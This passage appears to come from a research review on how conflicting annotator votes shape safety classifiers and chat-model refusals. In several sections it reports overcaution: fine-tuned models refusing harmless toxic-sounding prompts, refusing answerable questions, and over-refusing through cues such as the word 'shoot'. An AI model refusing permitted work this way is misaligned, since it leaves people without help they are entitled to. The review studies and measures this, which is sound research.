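In another test, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh gave each image a different image's votes. Accuracy fell to 12% and the loss rose to 2.297, close to the 2.303 (ln 10) that a network gets by giving all ten classes equal probability. The overall frequency of each vote was unchanged, so the network learned nothing useful about new images from frequencies alone.

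Safety datasets usually have far fewer than 50 votes per item. With five votes per image, the loss was 0.586 for soft labels and between 0.556 and 0.565 for the three hard-label methods. Hard labels also did better with 10, 25 and 50 votes. Their advantage tended to be larger for images whose sampled votes misrepresented the full set, perhaps because changing labels make it harder for a network to fit a misleading vote share exactly. With only five runs per setting, none of these differences is significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

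### Votes on the meaning and tone of text

Singh and colleagues compared majority labels with soft labels on two text datasets and on the more disputed images in CIFAR-10H. The text datasets were ChaosNLI, in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and POPQUORN, in which they rated how polite a text is. The researchers kept pretrained embeddings (numerical representations of each text or image) fixed and trained only a small classifier on them.

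| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, soft | Divergence, majority | Divergence, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| CIFAR-10H, disputed images | 50 | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Singh and colleagues report that soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on average, but the reductions calculated from the table are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The improvement on each dataset is well beyond chance, but it is smaller for text than the reported 32%.

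The models' uncertainty also came to match human disagreement somewhat more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the entropy of the predictions and the entropy of the votes rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak, even with 100 votes per item.

In *Perspectives in Play*, Muscato, Passaro and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two larger classifiers, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, on hate speech, abusive language, irony and opinions about controversial topics. They compared majority labels, soft labels and an ensemble with a separate model for each annotator. Soft labels gave the closest match to the annotators in all eight combinations of model and task, but the highest accuracy in only three. They gave the highest macro-F1 in seven. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all classes. Each class's F1 score combines the share of items assigned to the class that belong there with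 the share of the class's items that the model finds.

Part of this success reflects a weak baseline. On the hate speech data, the ensembles had an accuracy of 91.49% and a macro-F1 of 47.77%, which are the scores a model gets by labeling every post "not hate". The BERT model trained on majority labels scored almost the same. These models never predicted the rare class, hate, and soft labels may have helped mainly by keeping some probability on it.

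### Hateful or merely offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested three of the methods on the distinction between hateful, offensive and normal posts, which is closer to safety labeling. Its dataset, HateXplain, contains 20,148 posts, each labeled by three people. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for three epochs on majority labels, on soft labels, or with a separate output for each of the 106 annotators who had labeled at least 50 training posts. With the third method, they classified a new post by averaging the probabilities from all 106 outputs.

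| | Majority labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about hateful/offensive splits | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the damage and that developers should change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures do not establish this, because the test counts the majority label as correct. If 60% of people would call a certain kind of post hateful and 40% would call it offensive, the majority label will be "hateful" for only 60% of such posts with a 2–1 vote. A model that estimated these shares perfectly and always chose "hateful" would therefore score 60% on those posts, hardly more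 than the models in the study did.

Confidence is a better measure here, and both alternatives to majority labels improved it. The model with separate outputs for each annotator was the least confident when wrong, but also the least accurate on disputed posts. Some annotators had labeled few posts, so their outputs may have been poorly trained, and averaging the outputs removes most of the differences between annotators.

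A model can therefore match the split in annotators' votes more closely without agreeing with the majority more often. This matters to a developer who uses the model's probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person, but much less if the system only uses the most probable answer.

### New labels for borderline prompts

More careful labeling might also reduce the problem before training begins. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, relabeled difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers. They trained three classifiers on part of the data and selected prompts from the rest that the classifiers rated between 35% and 65% likely to be harmful. Six students described in one sentence what the user wanted and rated the harm on a four-point scale, which the researchers later reduced to "safe" or "harmful". This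 produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts.

On the 225 prompts with several annotations, the students' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If "safe" and "harmful" were equally common, 0.55 would mean two students agreed about 78% of the time. The students' labels matched the original WildGuardMix labels on 72.5% of prompts, so by that estimate the students disagreed with the original labels only slightly more than with each other.

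The researchers compared the two sets of labels by having a large model write a justification for each label and training a smaller model on the results. The smaller model's average F1 on held-out data was 0.800 with the original labels, 0.811 with the new labels, and 0.822 with the new labels plus the students' descriptions of intent.

The first gain is small, considering that more than a quarter of the labels had changed. In another part of the study, ten runs of a single training method had a standard deviation of 0.010, so a difference of 0.011 could be chance. Most prompts also had only one new annotation, so the comparison is mainly between two sources of single labels. The descriptions of intent added as much as the new labels did, which suggests that for borderline prompts, explaining a verdict may help a model as much as correcting it.

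### What a chat model does with conflicting examples

A classifier only has to give a probability, but a chat model has to answer or refuse. If its training data contains refusals to some borderline requests and helpful answers to similar ones, it might refuse new borderline requests at the same rate as in the data, learn to rely on a superficial feature that happens to separate the two groups, or keep its earlier policy.

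A direct test would be to fine-tune a chat model on many similar requests, vary the share of refusals in the training data from 10% to 90%, and measure how often the model refuses new requests of the same kind. No such experiment appears to have been published, and the available evidence comes from studies that varied something else.

The closest study to training on split safety votes is probably *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024), which concerns factual questions. Developers sometimes train a model to say "I don't know" by replacing its answers to questions on which it scores below a threshold. Two questions that the model represents similarly can then have different labels, one an answer and the other "I don't know". Models trained on such data refused many questions that they could have answered. The paper also describes a second conflict, which arises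 when a model learns the answer to a question during training but the label is still "I don't know".

This is consistent with a model that pools the labels of similar questions, since it would then refuse some known questions that resemble unknown ones. Under greedy decoding, the refusal rate could exceed the share of refusals in the data.

### Refusal rates and the share of refusals

How often a model refuses depends on the prompt, not just on the share of refusals in its training data. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals, so refusals made up just under 5% of the examples. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B refused more than 90% of toxic prompts, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B refused more than 75%. The models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that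 sounded toxic, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process.

The researchers explain this by the similarity between prompts. When a model trains on a refusal to prompt x, the probability of a refusal to another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to

K(x′, x),

which measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the model's parameters. Toxic and toxic-sounding prompts had a high similarity, and it hardly changed during training. If borderline prompts had conflicting labels, each refusal would push its neighbors toward refusal and each answer would push them back. On this account, the refusal rate for a new prompt should depend on the labels of the most similar examples, which makes it a local rate instead of a single rate for the whole dataset. Lu and colleagues did not test conflicting labels, so this remains a prediction.

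Developers may not know how many refusals their data contains. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) used a language model to check all 4.2 million examples in OpenOrca, a widely used instruction dataset, for responses that failed to fulfill the request. Many of the flagged responses were replies to unanswerable questions, so the category is broader than safety refusals. Each of five passes flagged about 3% of the examples, but only 1.28% were flagged in all five. Searching for a common list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", found only 4% of the cases that human annotators had identified.

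### Refusal templates and single words

The wording of refusals can also affect what a model learns from them. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In one version, each response to a harmful request began with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then gave a reason. In another, it gave only the reason. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests from AdvBench and with harmless but suspicious-sounding ones from XSTest.

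| Response to harmful requests in training | Complied with harmful requests | Complied with harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal and reason | 2% | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2% | 44% |
| One of 15 different refusals and reason | 2% | 55% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% | 80% |

Every version taught the model not to help with harmful requests, but its treatment of harmless ones varied by a factor of two. Even a polite opening without a refusal had nearly the same effect as the standard refusal. The model seems to learn the repeated opening as an easy response to alarming words, whereas a specific reason depends on the request.

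Kim and Kim tested this by adding the standard refusal only to training responses whose request contained a certain word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with requests containing the other four words was mostly unaffected. The effect was similar for "steal" (64% to 52%). For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusals were paired with other words, so most of that drop had another cause. With 50 test requests per word, the smaller effects are uncertain.

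This is the best evidence that a model could resolve conflicting labels through surface cues. If raters voted "refuse" more often when a borderline request mentioned shooting, a model could learn to refuse requests containing that word, including ones about photography. But all the training requests in this experiment were harmful and no response complied with them, so the labels conflicted only over the form of the response.

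### A small amount of noisy safety data

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, come closer to mixing good and bad answers. They fine-tuned chat models on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 safety examples per task. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, averaged over the seven tasks.

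| Added safety data | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Random examples from Aegis | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Random examples from BeaverTails | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| Selected refusals from BeaverTails | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm from BeaverTails to noisy, low-quality examples. The dataset contains many unsafe answers to harmful questions, and a random sample may have included some of them as responses to imitate. The training set in the last row contains only refusals to harmful requests, chosen because the model's own responses fell furthest short of them. Much of the improvement could therefore come from leaving out bad answers.

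If about 55% of the answers in the random sample were unsafe, as in the larger version of BeaverTails, the average rates of unsafe answers for Llama and Qwen would be close to the rate in their safety training data. That is probably a coincidence, because the same safety data had very different effects depending on the model and the rest of the training data. Llama's rate ranged from 14% after training on translation to 79% after training on a commonsense task, and Mistral's average was far above 55%.

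The study also compared training on safety examples that a model already handled well with training on examples it had failed, using the same one-sentence refusal for all. The failed examples improved safety more in all three models, as expected with cross-entropy loss. In a dataset of conflicting verdicts, the votes against the model's current policy would likewise produce the largest updates at first.

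### Whether the earlier policy survives

How far a model moves from its earlier policy also depends on the training method. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) trained models to refuse questions about an image when the image lacked the necessary evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning or a preference method called ORPO, the models refused 84% to 95% of such questions. After DPO, two sizes of InternVL3 refused only 40% and 31%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 89%. No model refused any of the 176 ordinary requests to describe an image.

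A model's high-confidence answers seem to be the hardest to change. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) divided wrong answers by whether the model was more or less confident in them than in its average correct answer. After the model was trained to reject wrong answers, the high-confidence errors persisted at a higher rate. If safety verdicts behave the same way, conflicting labels would mostly affect requests the model was already unsure about.

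The earlier experiment with random answers gives some support to this view, since Llama 2 still judged the toxicity of 77% of new statements correctly. But it tested only whether the model could recognize toxicity, and a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it.

The evidence is strongest against a uniform refusal rate. There is good reason to expect similar examples and surface cues to affect the model's behavior, and some reason to expect its earlier policy to survive where it was confident. The evidence doesn't show how much each of these three would influence a chat model on requests that split raters 60/40.

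### The case for keeping the disagreement

A developer who knows that 40% of raters object to an answer can treat that answer differently from one nobody objects to, and a classifier trained on these percentages can flag disputed requests for human review. Singh and colleagues argue that where people legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the correct training target.

Muhumuza and colleagues go further and recommend rating harm from 1 to 5 instead of separating hateful from offensive content. They also recommend annotators from the communities that the content targets. Because this work exposes people to abuse directed at themselves, they say it must be voluntary and fairly paid, with psychological support. Even with a finer scale, researchers still have to decide where to divide safe from harmful. The students who relabeled WildGuardMix used four levels and mostly differed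 by one, but their agreement was only moderate once the researchers reduced the levels to safe and harmful.

### The case for a written policy

Reproducing the vote shares makes little sense for a chatbot. If a chatbot refuses a request 60% of the time at random, a user who asks five times has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of getting an answer. The refusals inconvenience people who ask once but barely slow down anyone willing to keep asking. Two users with the same legitimate question could also get different treatment for no reason.

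A written rule can make the labels for such cases consistent. Glass and Miron had to decide whether "there is not enough information" counts as fulfilling a request. Under their codebook, it counts as compliance if the question lists it as an answer option and as noncompliance otherwise. Two annotators using the codebook reached a kappa of 0.93 on 150 examples. One had written the codebook and the other had received 15 minutes of coaching, so the result shows that people can apply the rule consistently but doesn't show that the rule is right.

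Rules written for people may also not work for automatic labeling. A second language model, given the same prompt as the first, gave the same label to only 19.5% of the examples that the first had unanimously labeled noncompliant. Most of the disagreement was again about missing information.

A policy is also a poor substitute for votes when raters disagree about values. It makes the labels agree by requiring raters to follow one side, so the training data no longer shows the disagreement. Someone has to be accountable for choosing that side, but nobody deliberately makes the choice when the label is set by a majority vote among whichever five raters happened to see the prompt.

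The two approaches can work together if the votes inform the policy and the policy determines the response. Suppose p is the probability that an answer would do harm. If a harmful answer costs H and an unnecessary refusal costs R, refusing is the better choice when

p > R / (R + H).

If answering a harmful request is four times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse when the probability of harm is above 20%. Soft labels, which record the share of votes, are most useful here because a model trained on majority labels tends to be too confident for such a rule to work well. But the vote share equals the probability of harm only if raters are estimating the same risk. When 40% of them object on moral grounds, the policy has to specify how much objection is enough for a refusal, because that number can't be calculated from the votes.

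This arrangement requires several votes only on the prompts that divide people. Ferrao and colleagues used the uncertainty of existing classifiers to choose which prompts to relabel, and a developer could choose which prompts get extra votes in the same way. A developer who keeps the individual votes can also derive new labels from them when the policy changes, which isn't possible with only the majority verdicts.
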